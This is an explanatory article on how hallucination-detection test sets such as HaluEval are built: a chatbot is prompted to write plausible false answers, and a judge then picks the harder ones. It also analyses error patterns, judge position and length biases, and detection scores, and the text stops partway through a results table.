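# Building hallucination test sets by having a chatbot write wrong answers and filtering for the hardest

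## Why the wrong answers in hallucination tests are often manufactured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not their facts are right. Researchers call the resulting errors hallucinations, meaning output that contradicts its source or the facts, or that can't be verified from them. To test whether a model can recognise hallucinations in a finished text, researchers need a supply of false answers. Since 2023, many have asked a chatbot to write false answers on purpose, then kept those that are hardest to spot. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) named this method sampling-then-filtering and used it to make 30,000 false answers, dialogue replies and summaries. The paper's benchmark (a fixed test set with a fixed way of scoring) is also called HaluEval and remains the best-known product of the method.

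In one example, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road, a nine-mile byway in Kentucky, and is also called the Midland Trail. The correct answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70".

That false answer is a hallucination by any definition, but definitions differ on less clear cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also counts fluent text that external evidence does not support. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of detection benchmarks, distinguishes faithfulness, which is support from a given source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. Suppose an answer about Zilpo Road correctly adds that the road runs through a national forest, but the passage that accompanies the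 question mentions no forest. The answer is factual but unfaithful, and whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which evidence the test designer has declared relevant.

### How often a model errs, and how well it spots errors

Hallucination testing can mean two different measurements. The first is a rate, the share of a model's answers to many prompts that contain a hallucination. The company Vectara publishes such rates for summaries of short news documents, and in August 2025 TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* listed figures from 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 4.9% for GPT-5 mini. Rates can be much higher on harder tasks. The HalluHard test has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated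 in about 30% of cases on this test with web search and about 60% without. Developers also use rates to compare versions of one product. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes an OpenAI report in which the late-October version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures.

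The second measurement is hallucination detection. The model under test receives a finished text and decides whether it contains a hallucination. Its score is the share of correct verdicts or a similar measure. When Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs like the one about Zilpo Road, it judged 62.59% of them correctly. That figure doesn't directly measure how often ChatGPT would have got the highway wrong if it had answered the question itself.

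In practice, the two measurements depend on each other. Nobody reads every summary behind a leaderboard of hallucination rates; Vectara uses a detector, a model it trained for the purpose. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) examines that detector's weaknesses and proposes a replacement, FaithJudge, which shows a judging model human-labelled errors from other models' responses to the same article. A detector's mistakes can greatly inflate the reported rate. Suppose a model errs in 2% of its summaries, and a detector catches 90% of those errors but also flags 5% of the sound summaries. The leaderboard will show 1.8% plus 4.9%, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

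There is a theoretical link as well. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and turn a language model into a classifier by a simple rule: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They then imagine a test that is half valid statements and half errors picked uniformly at random, and prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

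where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is its misclassification rate on the test, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are at the threshold. With birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term is tiny, and a well-calibrated model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones must often state wrong ones. But the inequality runs in one direction only: good classification does not guarantee a low error rate. Its classifier is also a threshold on probabilities, not a verdict in words, and its false statements are random, not picked for difficulty. Nobody can feed a HaluEval score into it.

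Models that write more accurately also tend to be better at finding errors, but the match is imperfect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately 14 models described people, places and things in Chinese with how well they located errors in Chinese texts, and found a correlation of 0.83.

### Why a detection test needs false answers

An item in a detection test has a question, a source passage (which some tests leave out), an answer, and a label that records whether the answer contains a hallucination. According to the passage in the Zilpo Road item, drivers reach the byway from U.S. Highway 60, and the nearby town of Morehead lies on US 60, "the historic Midland Trail", and on Interstate 64.

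Questions and passages are easy to find. Li and colleagues took theirs for this task from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require a reader to combine several facts. But such a dataset records only the gold answer, the one its makers regard as correct. If a test contained only gold answers, a model that replied "no hallucination" every time would get full marks. So each gold answer needs a false counterpart, which machine-learning researchers call a negative sample. Li and colleagues showed the test model either the true or the false answer from each pair, at random, which lowers the expected score for always replying "no hallucination" to 50%.

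Qiu and colleagues argue against using models' natural errors as negative samples because these errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are expensive to annotate.

One reason to manufacture wrong answers is that real ones can be rare. Collecting 10,000 false summaries from a model that errs in 1.5% of them would mean checking about 670,000 summaries. Li and colleagues met a milder form of the problem in a separate part of HaluEval, for which people labelled ordinary ChatGPT responses. They started from a set of 52,000 instructions, had ChatGPT respond three times to each, and kept the 5,000 whose responses agreed least, on the theory that disagreement is a sign of invention. Three people then judged one response to each. Their 15,000 judgements identified only 977 responses with hallucinations, even though the search had been narrowed to the instructions thought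 most likely to produce them.

The errors that models make on their own are also unpredictable. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. When they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. A test designer who wants a thousand errors about dates, or one error for each question in a list, cannot count on getting them this way. One model's errors may also be of little use in predicting the next model's.

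Annotation is the worst of the four. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of natural errors whose source passages average 9,300 characters. After two rounds of training, a single annotator from their team of 18 was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Some samples needed six labels to reach a majority.

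The rarity of natural hallucinations seems the weakest of these reasons, since anyone can raise the error rate by asking harder questions, as the HalluHard figures show. But harder questions don't reduce the work of labelling. A manufactured error needs no separate labelling, because whoever changed 60 to 70 knows that the answer is false and which characters make it false. Chen and colleagues reply that this control over the errors is partly an illusion, because a chatbot told to write a falsehood may fail to do so, and the supposedly correct text may contain a natural hallucination that nobody noticed.

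### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by how the false content got into them. The Zilpo Road question can illustrate all three of their classes.

Suppose a user gives a chatbot the question and the passage, and the chatbot replies "Interstate 64". This is a natural error, meaning that the model made it while doing the intended task and somebody identified it afterwards. The errors in RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six models wrote from retrieved documents, are of this kind.

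Suppose a researcher withholds the passage, expecting the model not to know Kentucky's roads and to guess. If it guesses "U.S. Highway 23", the error is semi-natural, because the model made the mistake itself but the researcher arranged the conditions that provoked it. PsiloQA withheld context in this way, while HaluEval-Wild selected real user queries that were likely to cause errors.

Finally, the researcher might give the chatbot the passage and the correct answer and ask for a plausible wrong one. If the chatbot then writes "U.S. Highway 70", that is a synthetic error, because the chatbot was asked to get the answer wrong.

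The categories on this scale can overlap. Chen and colleagues count their TRIVIA+ errors as natural, yet they kept only questions on which one large model's answer shared almost no wording with the gold answer, which is a selection of conditions in Belikova and Rykov's sense. The model and the task determine which natural errors a test contains, while the designer's instructions determine the synthetic ones. Belikova and Rykov warn that good performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

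### The general scheme

All the methods in this field are variations on one procedure. Write $q$ for the question, $c$ for the source passage if there is one, and $a^*$ for the gold answer. A model $G$, the generator, draws $n$ candidate answers under an instruction $r$:

$$a_1, \dots, a_n \sim G(q, c, a^*, r).$$

A selection rule $S$ then keeps some of the candidates, $K = S(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Finally, people or other models check that each answer in $K$ is false given $q$ and the evidence. Answers that pass this check enter the dataset with the label "hallucinated".

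For the generated part of HaluEval, ChatGPT writes two candidates ($n = 2$), under two styles of instruction, and then picks the one that looks better. There is no separate check on the 30,000 results, and Li and colleagues list the need for further quality control among their limitations. To build HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues had three models insert errors into true texts and kept a result only if all three scored it above a threshold, so selection and checking are largely one step. People then inspected 100 samples from each subset. Other designers select for difficulty, keeping a candidate only if some detector classifies it as true.

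The same notation also describes natural errors. The generator receives $q$ and perhaps $c$, but not the gold answer or any instruction to err, and $S$ may keep every answer. Nobody knows which answers are false before the check, so the check alone must identify them.

### What makes a negative hard

A hard negative is a false answer that a reader easily mistakes for a correct one. For a question about Zilpo Road, "Lake Michigan" would be useless as a false answer because it isn't a road. "U.S. Highway 70" is a hard negative because it has the right form and length and differs from the correct answer by one digit.

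Even so, the difficulty of a false answer depends on what else the reader can see. A reader who has the passage only needs to find the number 60, while one who doesn't has to know Kentucky's roads. Li and colleagues saw this effect across the whole question-answering task. With the false answers unchanged, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 62.59% to 76.83% when they gave it relevant facts from Wikipedia.

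Designers also can't rely on a generator to write harder errors when asked. Qiu and colleagues had their generators write errors at three levels. An obvious error turns an Israeli music duo into a Norwegian one, a moderate error moves an actress from season 16 of a television show to season 13, and a subtle error shortens a song's 29-week run to 28. The models under test recognised 87.5% of the false texts at the obvious level, 76.7% at the moderate level and 81.6% at the subtle level. The subtle errors were easier to catch than the moderate ones, perhaps because the instructions for subtle texts also called for extra invented details, which give a detector more to notice. This is a good reason to select answers by testing how hard they are for a reader or a model.

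Designers go to this trouble because easy wrong answers don't help show which model is better. If a test has 1,000 wrong answers, and 900 are so crude that every model catches them, two models that catch 40 and 60 of the other 100 will score 94% and 96%. A slightly different draw of questions could erase that two-point gap. On the 100 harder answers alone, the gap is twenty points.

Wrong answers selected for being hard to detect also don't stay hard, and their difficulty depends on the detector. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model on some of HaluEval's question-answering examples and tested it on others. It scored 0.996 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. The filtered wrong answers were easy for that detector, possibly because it had learned traces of how they were made.

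In 2023, ChatGPT scored 62.59% on the question-answering task, which was among the better results. GPT-3 scored 49.21%, and the small open model Alpaca scored 6.68%. Li and colleagues suggest that models do poorly because the false answers closely resemble true ones except in the key facts. That may explain GPT-3's score, but it cannot explain Alpaca's, since random guessing would score about 50%. If Alpaca had given the wrong yes-or-no verdict 93% of the time, reversing its verdicts would have made it an excellent detector. More probably, it often failed to give a usable verdict. ChatGPT's score is complicated by its role in building the test, since it both wrote the false answers and chose among them, and some of those answers may not be false.

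Belikova and Rykov treat a detection score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark. This matters when a benchmark's makers chose its contents for their power to mislead, because it is then unclear what a model's low score measures.

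## Prompting a chatbot to write plausible false answers

To build the generated part of HaluEval, Li and colleagues drew items at random from the training sets of three older datasets and made 10,000 false texts for each of three tasks. Besides the HotpotQA questions, they used conversations from OpenDialKG, in which pairs of crowd workers chat about films, music, books or sport, and news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, each with a summary. Each item already had a correct text and some evidence for it, so ChatGPT only had to turn the correct text into a false one.

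### The instruction and its four patterns

The instruction has three parts. The intention description tells ChatGPT that its role is to take a question, the right answer and the relevant knowledge, and write an answer that sounds plausible but is false. The hallucination pattern describes a type of error, such as contradicting the knowledge. The demonstration is a worked example of the pattern, like the Zilpo Road item with "U.S. Highway 70" as its false answer. The new item follows, with a blank for ChatGPT to fill. The false answer may be at most about five words longer than the right one, so false answers can still be longer on average.

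The four patterns for question answering come from a study of real mistakes. In *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023) gave 200 HotpotQA questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and sorted its 70 wrong answers into four types.

A comprehension error is a misreading of the question. One badly worded question asks whether the Shiloh Shepherd or the American Hairless Terrier is a rare breed derived from the Rat Terrier. GPT-3.5 misread it and named a third breed, the Teddy Roosevelt Terrier, instead of choosing between the two.

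A factualness error is a wrong fact. For example, GPT-3.5 said that the New Orleans Outfall Canals are 22 miles long and the Augusta Canal is 7 miles long, so it denied that they are the same length. According to HotpotQA, they are.

A specificity error is an answer at the wrong level of detail. For example, GPT-3.5 replied "author" when asked what profession Kōbō Abe and Agatha Christie share, but the gold answer is "playwright".

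An inference error is a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote that Muse has three members and The Raconteurs have four, but concluded that Muse has more.

The specificity pattern is a problem because "author" is true of both writers. Whether it is a hallucination depends on the labelling rule, on which researchers disagree. A labelling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes the line "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination". Under that prompt, "author" is not a hallucination because it doesn't contradict the reference answer, contradict itself or get a specific, checkable detail wrong. In HaluEval, an answer that is too general counts as hallucinated.

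This would be a minor quibble if such answers were rare, as they are among natural errors. They aren't rare in HaluEval:

| Pattern | Natural errors of GPT-3.5 (Zheng and colleagues) | False answers in HaluEval (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 11 of 70 (16%) | 2,280 of 10,000 (23%) |
| Factualness | 46 of 70 (66%) | 1,378 of 10,000 (14%) |
| Specificity | 6 of 70 (9%) | 5,102 of 10,000 (51%) |
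| Inference | 7 of 70 (10%) | 1,240 of 10,000 (12%) |

The two columns probably differ because ChatGPT tends to use some patterns more than others. The choice of dataset can't explain the difference, since both columns come from HotpotQA questions. Li and colleagues put all the patterns into one instruction, and in the versions for dialogue and summaries they joined them with "or", so ChatGPT could apparently use any of them. A slightly too vague answer may be the easiest plausible falsehood to write. When ChatGPT later chose between the two candidates for each question, it may also have favoured vague answers because they are nearly right.

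The counts call for some caution, because Li and colleagues don't explain how they decided which pattern each answer follows. HaluEval's instruction lists factual contradiction first, while the paper's text lists comprehension first, so the top two figures in the right-hand column may be swapped. The pattern labels are unreliable, at least for summaries, because the paper counts 2,614 false summaries of the first pattern but reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise 3,106 of them. But if the specificity figure is even roughly right, about half of the question-answering set follows the pattern most likely to produce true answers.

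### Patterns for dialogue and summaries

The dialogue patterns come from Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*. They studied chatbots that take their facts from a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements such as "Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*", and divided the errors into eight types. Li and colleagues adopted three of these, all of which put a wrong name or thing in place of the right one:

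- Extrinsic-soft errors substitute something very similar. In the demonstration, Steven Spielberg replaces Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*.
- Extrinsic-hard errors substitute something dissimilar of the same general kind.
- Extrinsic-grouped errors, as Li and colleagues use the term, substitute something of a different kind altogether, as if a country had directed the film.

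Of the 10,000 false dialogue replies, 8,330 are extrinsic-soft, which makes the set closer to natural chatbot behaviour than the question-answering set is. When Das and colleagues had people label 800 replies from a chatbot built on GPT-2, extrinsic-soft errors were the most common type. They made up 56% to 70% of the errors in these three categories, depending on the method used to select the chatbot's words. HaluEval's dialogue patterns leave out some natural errors, such as when a chatbot misuses a fact from the graph or repeats a mistake from earlier in the conversation.

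Das and colleagues also built false replies without a chatbot. Their program replaced a name with another whose recorded facts were most like (or most unlike) those of the original. It rejected any name that was the same as the original, had already come up in the conversation or had a direct link to the original in the graph. Unlike a program that swaps names, a chatbot can rewrite a whole sentence around its error, but HaluEval's instruction has no equivalent of those three checks.

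*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much of the unsupported content in machine-written summaries is true. Li and colleagues drew on this paper for the summaries in HaluEval, so one of their three patterns is "factual", for summaries with true information that a reader can't infer from the document. The other two are "non-factual", for invented or incorrect information, and "intrinsic", for contradictions of the document.

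The factual pattern fits badly with the rest of the instruction, because the intention description calls for a factually incorrect summary and the pattern, a few lines later, calls for a factual one. The demonstration, about a neglected chameleon that a dog walker found at Marl Park, also has a problem. The document in the prompt never mentions Cardiff, but both summaries do. The false one places the animal in "a Cardiff park", and the one ChatGPT is supposed to regard as right places it in Cardiff Bay. If mentioning Cardiff is what makes the false summary unfaithful, the right one is unfaithful too.

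### One-pass and conversational prompting

HaluEval has two candidates for each item, a one-pass version for which ChatGPT received the whole instruction in a single message and a conversational version for which it received the instruction piece by piece. In the conversational version, the researchers checked at each stage that ChatGPT had mastered what it had been given, though a chatbot's assurance that it has mastered a method is weak evidence that it has. They expected the two versions to yield different kinds of false answer, but they don't report how often the candidates differed or which version produced better ones.

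The settings allowed ChatGPT's answers to vary a lot. Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to 1.0, so ChatGPT drew words in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them. They did not cut off improbable words or penalise repeated ones. Answers could run to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than an answer like "U.S. Highway 70". The researchers later used ChatGPT and other models as detectors, with the temperature set to zero to make the verdicts as repeatable as possible.

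### Editing a known truth

In both versions, ChatGPT had the right answer and the supporting knowledge in its input when it wrote the false one. Natural errors, by contrast, often occur because the model lacks the relevant facts. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on the same kind of question. The model got 70 of their 200 questions wrong from memory, but only 14 when they supplied the relevant evidence. Of the 46 factual errors it made from memory, they traced 40 to facts it could not produce even when asked for them directly, and 6 to facts it had learned but failed to recall.

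A model that hasn't learned which highway leads to Zilpo Road answers with whatever its training makes likely, perhaps a better-known road in the same state. HaluEval's generator is given the correct answer, 60, and produces something close to it. The result may be a mistake that no model lacking the answer would make. Showing the generator the correct answer does let it keep the false answer similar in form, and the evidence gives it realistic details to distort.

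Other designs give the generator less information. *MedHalu* (2024) produces false answers to health questions using a prompt worded much like HaluEval's, and gives the generator an expert's answer but no separate passage. In its example, the expert advises feeding a newborn as soon as possible after delivery, and the false answer recommends waiting at least 24 hours.

*Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers* (2024) also withholds the correct answer from the generator, which receives a question and a request for 25 wrong answers, each paired with a correct statement. Asked what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, the generator replied that the seeds grow inside them, that the seeds are poisonous and that they cause stomach ulcers. These look more like beliefs someone might hold than "U.S. Highway 70" does. But the generator still produced these errors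 because it was asked to, and the designer now depends on it to distinguish false answers from true ones.

That dependence can cause problems even in an example that researchers picked themselves. *DSCC-HS* (2025) uses a prompt in which one model plays both a factual expert and a deceptive agent, writing a correct answer and then a false one. The sample question is what people use to cut paper. The correct answer is scissors, and the supposedly false one is that people typically use a knife because it gives a cleaner edge. People may not typically use a knife, but plenty do, and for that reason.

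### Choosing the error type

A designer can let the generator choose the type of error or assign one. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried both for *MedHallu*, a medical benchmark distinct from the similarly named *MedHalu*, and found that free choice worked better. This makes sense, because many types of error don't fit many questions. For example, a generator told to misstate a number has to add one if the answer has none, and the addition may look out of place. But free choice also lets the generator produce mostly one type of error. In MedHallu, 76% of the false answers misinterpret the question, and only 0.5% contain fabricated evidence.

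Assigning the types prevents this. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, defined 11 types, decided by hand which of them could occur in which tasks, and sampled 10,000 source items for each. GPT-4o then had to produce the assigned error whether or not it suited the item. *MedHalu* also assigns a type in its prompt.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) assign error types only after checking that they fit. They insert errors into human-written reviews of scientific papers, one sentence at a time. A number error, for instance, requires a sentence that contains a number. A model then checks whether a more specific version of the error would be natural in that sentence, given the sentence's topic, such as the paper's novelty or its experiments. This seems the best of the three arrangements, since it controls the mixture of errors without forcing them into sentences where they don't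 fit. However, it requires many extra model calls, and the mixture depends partly on which sentences the reviewers wrote.

### Marked spans, more candidates and more generators

Qiu and colleagues tell the generator which parts of a text to change, whereas HaluEval's generator may rewrite the whole answer. For their Wikipedia passages, a program first finds the names, dates, numbers and similar items, then selects 10%, 25% or 60% of them to change. These targets partly reflect the errors models make naturally. In an earlier collection of model-written texts, Qiu and colleagues had found high error rates for numbers and dates, and notable ones for people and man-made objects. They keep both the original and the altered words, so they can later test whether a model finds the changes and restores the original facts.

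This control limits the kinds of error the method can produce. Editing a name or a date can't easily reproduce the mistake about Muse and The Raconteurs, in which the conclusion was wrong even though every number was right.

*HalluDial* (2024) reverses the order. The generator first writes a reply that contradicts the knowledge it was given, then identifies the false part and explains why it is false. The generator can make any kind of error, but the method relies on it to locate that error correctly, and Xu and colleagues list misidentified locations among the common faults in their raw data.

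The number of candidates also varies. HaluEval has two for each item, while Xu and colleagues drew five from GPT-4o, also at a temperature of 1.0. More candidates give a filter more to choose from. If 60% of a generator's candidates were both false and plausible, and the candidates were independent, at least one of two would be usable 84% of the time, and at least one of five 99% of the time. But they aren't independent, because a generator tends to repeat itself when it answers the same question several times. A yes-or-no question like the one about the canals has only one short wrong answer, and drawing it again gives the filter nothing new to choose from.

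Using more than one generator adds variety. HaluEval's generated texts all share the phrasing patterns of ChatGPT in 2023, and a detector may recognize those patterns. Qiu and colleagues chose three generators from different developers (Qwen3.5, GLM4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick) so that no single model's style would mark the false texts. The three models may still share some patterns, and Qiu and colleagues don't report a single-generator version for comparison.

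### What a later step has to catch

The most damaging failure is an answer that was meant to be false but is true. MedHallu's own definitions include examples. Pandit and colleagues illustrate incomplete information with the question of how penicillin treats strep throat and the answer "Penicillin kills bacteria", which is correct but incomplete. They illustrate misinterpretation of the question, the type that makes up 76% of the dataset, by asking whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis and answering that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function and collagen synthesis. That answer is irrelevant but not false, so a detector that checks only facts would be right to pass it but would be marked wrong.

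A generator may also return the gold answer, either word for word or paraphrased. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues use a model to compare each edited sentence with the original, and they discard those that mean the same. This catches copies, but an edited sentence can differ in meaning and still be true. For example, replacing "playwright" with "author" in a sentence about Agatha Christie changes its meaning but doesn't make it false, because she was both.

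A chatbot may also refuse to write false answers, since developers train chatbots to avoid misleading people. In the slightly different setting of *Shared Imagination* (2024), some models wrote questions about invented concepts and others answered them. The answering models occasionally apologised and declined because the concept seemed to be fictional. If a chatbot asked to write false answers did the same, its apology would end up in the dataset with the label "hallucinated" unless somebody removed it.

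Sometimes the generator writes a false answer but adds a note that it is fictional or explains what it has changed. Such an answer is useless for testing, because a detector can find the error without knowing anything about the subject. To prevent this, the prompt in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) forbids any warning that the response is "imaginary, speculative, anecdotal, or incorrect", and any mention of the model's thought process or of its being an AI. HaluEval's instruction has no such rule.

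These faults occur in single answers, so a checker can find them one at a time. A narrow range of errors is harder to notice because each answer may be acceptable while the collection is lopsided, as with the 8,330 similar-name swaps in HaluEval's dialogues. Filtering can't add kinds of error that the generator never wrote, so the prompts have to produce them, for instance by assigning error types or changing the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues did both, drawing a separate set of three examples for each item so that GPT-4o would not keep imitating the same few.

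Even with these precautions, many of their candidates were unusable. GPT-4o's own check passed 82.3% of them, and when Xu and colleagues examined a sample of those that passed by hand, they accepted only about two thirds without changes.

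## Asking a judge to pick the more plausible falsehood

After ChatGPT had written two false answers to a question, Li and colleagues asked it to judge which was more plausible and closer to the right answer. Only the answer it chose went into HaluEval, because they expected models to find a more plausible falsehood harder to recognise.

### How the filter works

In the judging prompt, ChatGPT receives a question, two answers and the relevant knowledge, with an instruction to select the "best and correct answer". Worked examples then pair a right answer with a false one. In the Zilpo Road example, Answer 1 is "U.S. Highway 60", Answer 2 is "U.S. Highway 70", and the recorded choice is Answer 1. The item to be judged comes last and has the same layout, but both of its answers are false.

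The examples lead ChatGPT to look for a right answer, and Li and colleagues expected it to choose the false answer that most resembled one. Under the rules at the end of the prompt, ChatGPT may pick at random if the two answers are the same, should pick the better one if both are incorrect, and must always choose one. The prompts for dialogue replies and summaries follow the same plan.

The judge has to pick one answer, so its choice doesn't show that the answer would fool anyone. If the two candidates for the Zilpo Road question were "Lake Michigan" and "Lake Huron", one of them would enter the dataset as the harder answer, even if the judge would rate both as certainly false. A filter that kept only the answers a detector accepts as true would drop both.

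The judge also gets the passage, while a model taking HaluEval's standard question-answering test gets only the question and one answer. This can change which falsehood seems more plausible. Suppose the candidates were "U.S. Highway 70" and "Interstate 64". The judge might pick the interstate because, according to the passage, it runs by the nearby town of Morehead. A test model without the passage could reject the interstate just because the question asks for a US highway, in which case the filter would have kept the easier answer.

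A more serious problem is that one of the "false" answers may be true by accident. A good judge that follows its instructions will choose the true answer, which then enters the dataset with the label "hallucinated". If the judge chose between two candidates, each with an independent 10% chance of being true, and always recognised a true one, 19% of the chosen answers would be true. Unless someone removes the true answers first, a better judge therefore leads to more wrong labels.

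### How much a choice between two can add

To estimate how much the filter could achieve, suppose the plausibility of each candidate false answer to a question is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a perfect judge picks the most plausible of $n$ candidates, the expected gain over a random pick is $e_n\sigma$, where $e_2 = 1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$ and $e_5 \approx 1.16$. Choosing from two candidates gains about half a standard deviation, and choosing from five, as Xu and colleagues could, gains about twice as much.

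Real judges make mistakes, and two answers to one question tend to be alike. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's ratings and true plausibility among the candidates for a question, and let $r$ be the correlation between the plausibility of one candidate and that of another for the same question. The expected gain becomes

$$\rho\,\sqrt{1-r}\;e_n\,\sigma.$$

A judge doesn't help if it chooses at random ($\rho = 0$), and even a perfect judge doesn't help if the candidates are identical ($r = 1$), as they must often be for yes-or-no questions.

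If $\rho$ and $r$ are both 0.5, which seems a reasonable guess, the gain from two candidates is only $0.2\sigma$. Without a filter, a detector that catches every false answer of below-average plausibility would catch half of the false answers. With a perfect judge and independent candidates, it would catch only a quarter, since both candidates would have to be below average. With $\rho$ and $r$ at 0.5, it would still catch 42%. About half of HaluEval's test items show the right answer, so the filter would lower the detector's overall accuracy by about four percentage points.

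If either the one-pass or the conversational prompt regularly produced more plausible falsehoods, the filter would mostly select that prompt's output. A designer could then get nearly the same dataset by using that prompt alone, without the judge.

Li and colleagues report no comparison of filtered with unfiltered answers, so the gain from filtering is unknown. They could have measured it by also testing a model on the rejected answers. With 10,000 kept and 10,000 rejected answers for each task, even a difference of two percentage points in the share the model caught would be too large to attribute to chance. The missing comparison is the most important gap in the evidence for the filter, because a low score on HaluEval alone can't show that filtering made the answers harder.

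### The judge's biases

In the printed template, the one-pass answer always comes first and the conversational answer second. The paper mentions neither shuffling the answers nor asking again in the opposite order. This is a weakness because language models comparing two texts often favour one position regardless of content, which is called position bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges and found strong position bias in all of them, mostly towards the first answer. HaluEval's judge was a version of GPT-3.5. The judge's examples may have made the bias worse, since the correct text comes first in the example printed for each of the three tasks.

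Newer judges have the same problem, but not always in the same direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such comparisons and also leaned heavily towards the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 and leaned less heavily.

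*DIAL* (2026) notes that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. The candidates in HaluEval's filter are probably close in quality most of the time, because one model wrote both with the same aim.

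Suppose the judge chose the first answer in half of the comparisons because of its position alone. The gain in plausibility would be half as large, and if the other choices split evenly, one-pass answers would make up three quarters of the dataset. But the answers would be no easier than if Li and colleagues had chosen them at random, so position bias mainly makes the filter less effective. A designer can detect the bias by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons, and can choose at random when the verdicts disagree. The judge could also score each answer separately. *Split and Merge* (2023) points out that this removes position bias, but that the scores may be hard to interpret.

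A judge's preference for a certain style can do more harm, because it skews the whole dataset in one direction. Judges tend to favour their own writing, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that this may be part of a wider preference for text with low perplexity, meaning wording the judge finds predictable. ChatGPT wrote both of HaluEval's candidates, so it couldn't favour its own work over another model's, but it may have preferred the candidate more typical of its style. *UDA* (2025) compared several judges on one dataset and found that some underrated their own answers by up to 38% while others overrated them by up to 90%, so a designer can't correct for self-preference with a standard figure.

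*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that judges also tend to favour longer answers. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), the false answers in HaluEval's question-answering set average 66 characters and the right ones 14. The judge's preference may be one reason for this difference, but the generator could also have produced it on its own. We could only tell by comparing the lengths of the selected false answers with those of the rejected candidates.

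It is hard to say whether these preferences made the test easier or harder for ChatGPT itself. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), GPT-4o inserted the errors and was also the best at finding them, perhaps because it recognised its own patterns. But HaluEval's filter kept the answers that ChatGPT picked as more plausible, and a model may be more likely to mistake such answers for correct ones.

### ChatGPT's results on the finished set

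Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the finished items under four conditions. In the standard condition, it saw one text and had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the text contained a hallucination. In the other three, they added facts retrieved from Wikipedia, asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, or supplied the true text for contrast. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

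| Condition | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 |
| With retrieved knowledge | 76.83 | 73.80 | not tested |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 |
| With the true text for contrast | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 |

They did not test retrieved knowledge on summaries because the model already had the source document.

The standard scores don't show which kind of mistake ChatGPT made, and this varied widely between tasks. Each task included about 5,000 true texts and 5,000 false ones. ChatGPT's question-answering score corresponds to 3,741 wrong verdicts, and Li and colleagues count 3,109 false answers that it failed to recognise. If both figures come from the same run, ChatGPT missed about 62% of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the right ones. For summaries, the same calculation gives 77% missed and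 6% wrongly flagged. For dialogue, it gives 18% missed and 37% wrongly flagged, so most of the mistakes there were true replies judged false. Much of ChatGPT's score therefore reflects how readily it answered "Yes" on each task, which can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the false texts.

Li and colleagues also sorted the missed texts by error pattern:

| Task and pattern | False texts in the dataset | Missed by ChatGPT |
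|---|---|---|
| Question answering: comprehension | 2,280 | 1,559 |
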